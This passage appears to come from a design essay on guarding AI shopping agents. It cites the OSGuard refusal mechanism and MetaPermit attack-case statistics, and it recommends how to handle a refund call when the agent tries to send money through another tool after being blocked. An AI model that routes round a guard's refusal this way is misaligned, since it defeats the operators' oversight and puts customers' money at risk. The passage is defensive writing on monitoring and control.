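The operator can avoid some guesswork by watching what the agent does after a refusal. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard blocks an unsafe action, explains why and lets the agent propose another from the same state. The shop could also end the run after a set number of refusals, but the limit shouldn't be too strict. In MetaPermit's attack cases, more than half of the agents that received an explained refusal were refused at least once more, yet half of them still completed the user's task.

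For call 23, the shop should therefore hold the refund and tell the agent to compare the account with the order. An overzealous or careless agent will probably correct the account, which delays the refund by a few seconds. If the agent tries to send the money to the same account through another tool, the shop should revoke its access to payments and pause the run. The shop can do this before it knows whether an attacker is involved, because customers can wait for their refunds while someone finds out.
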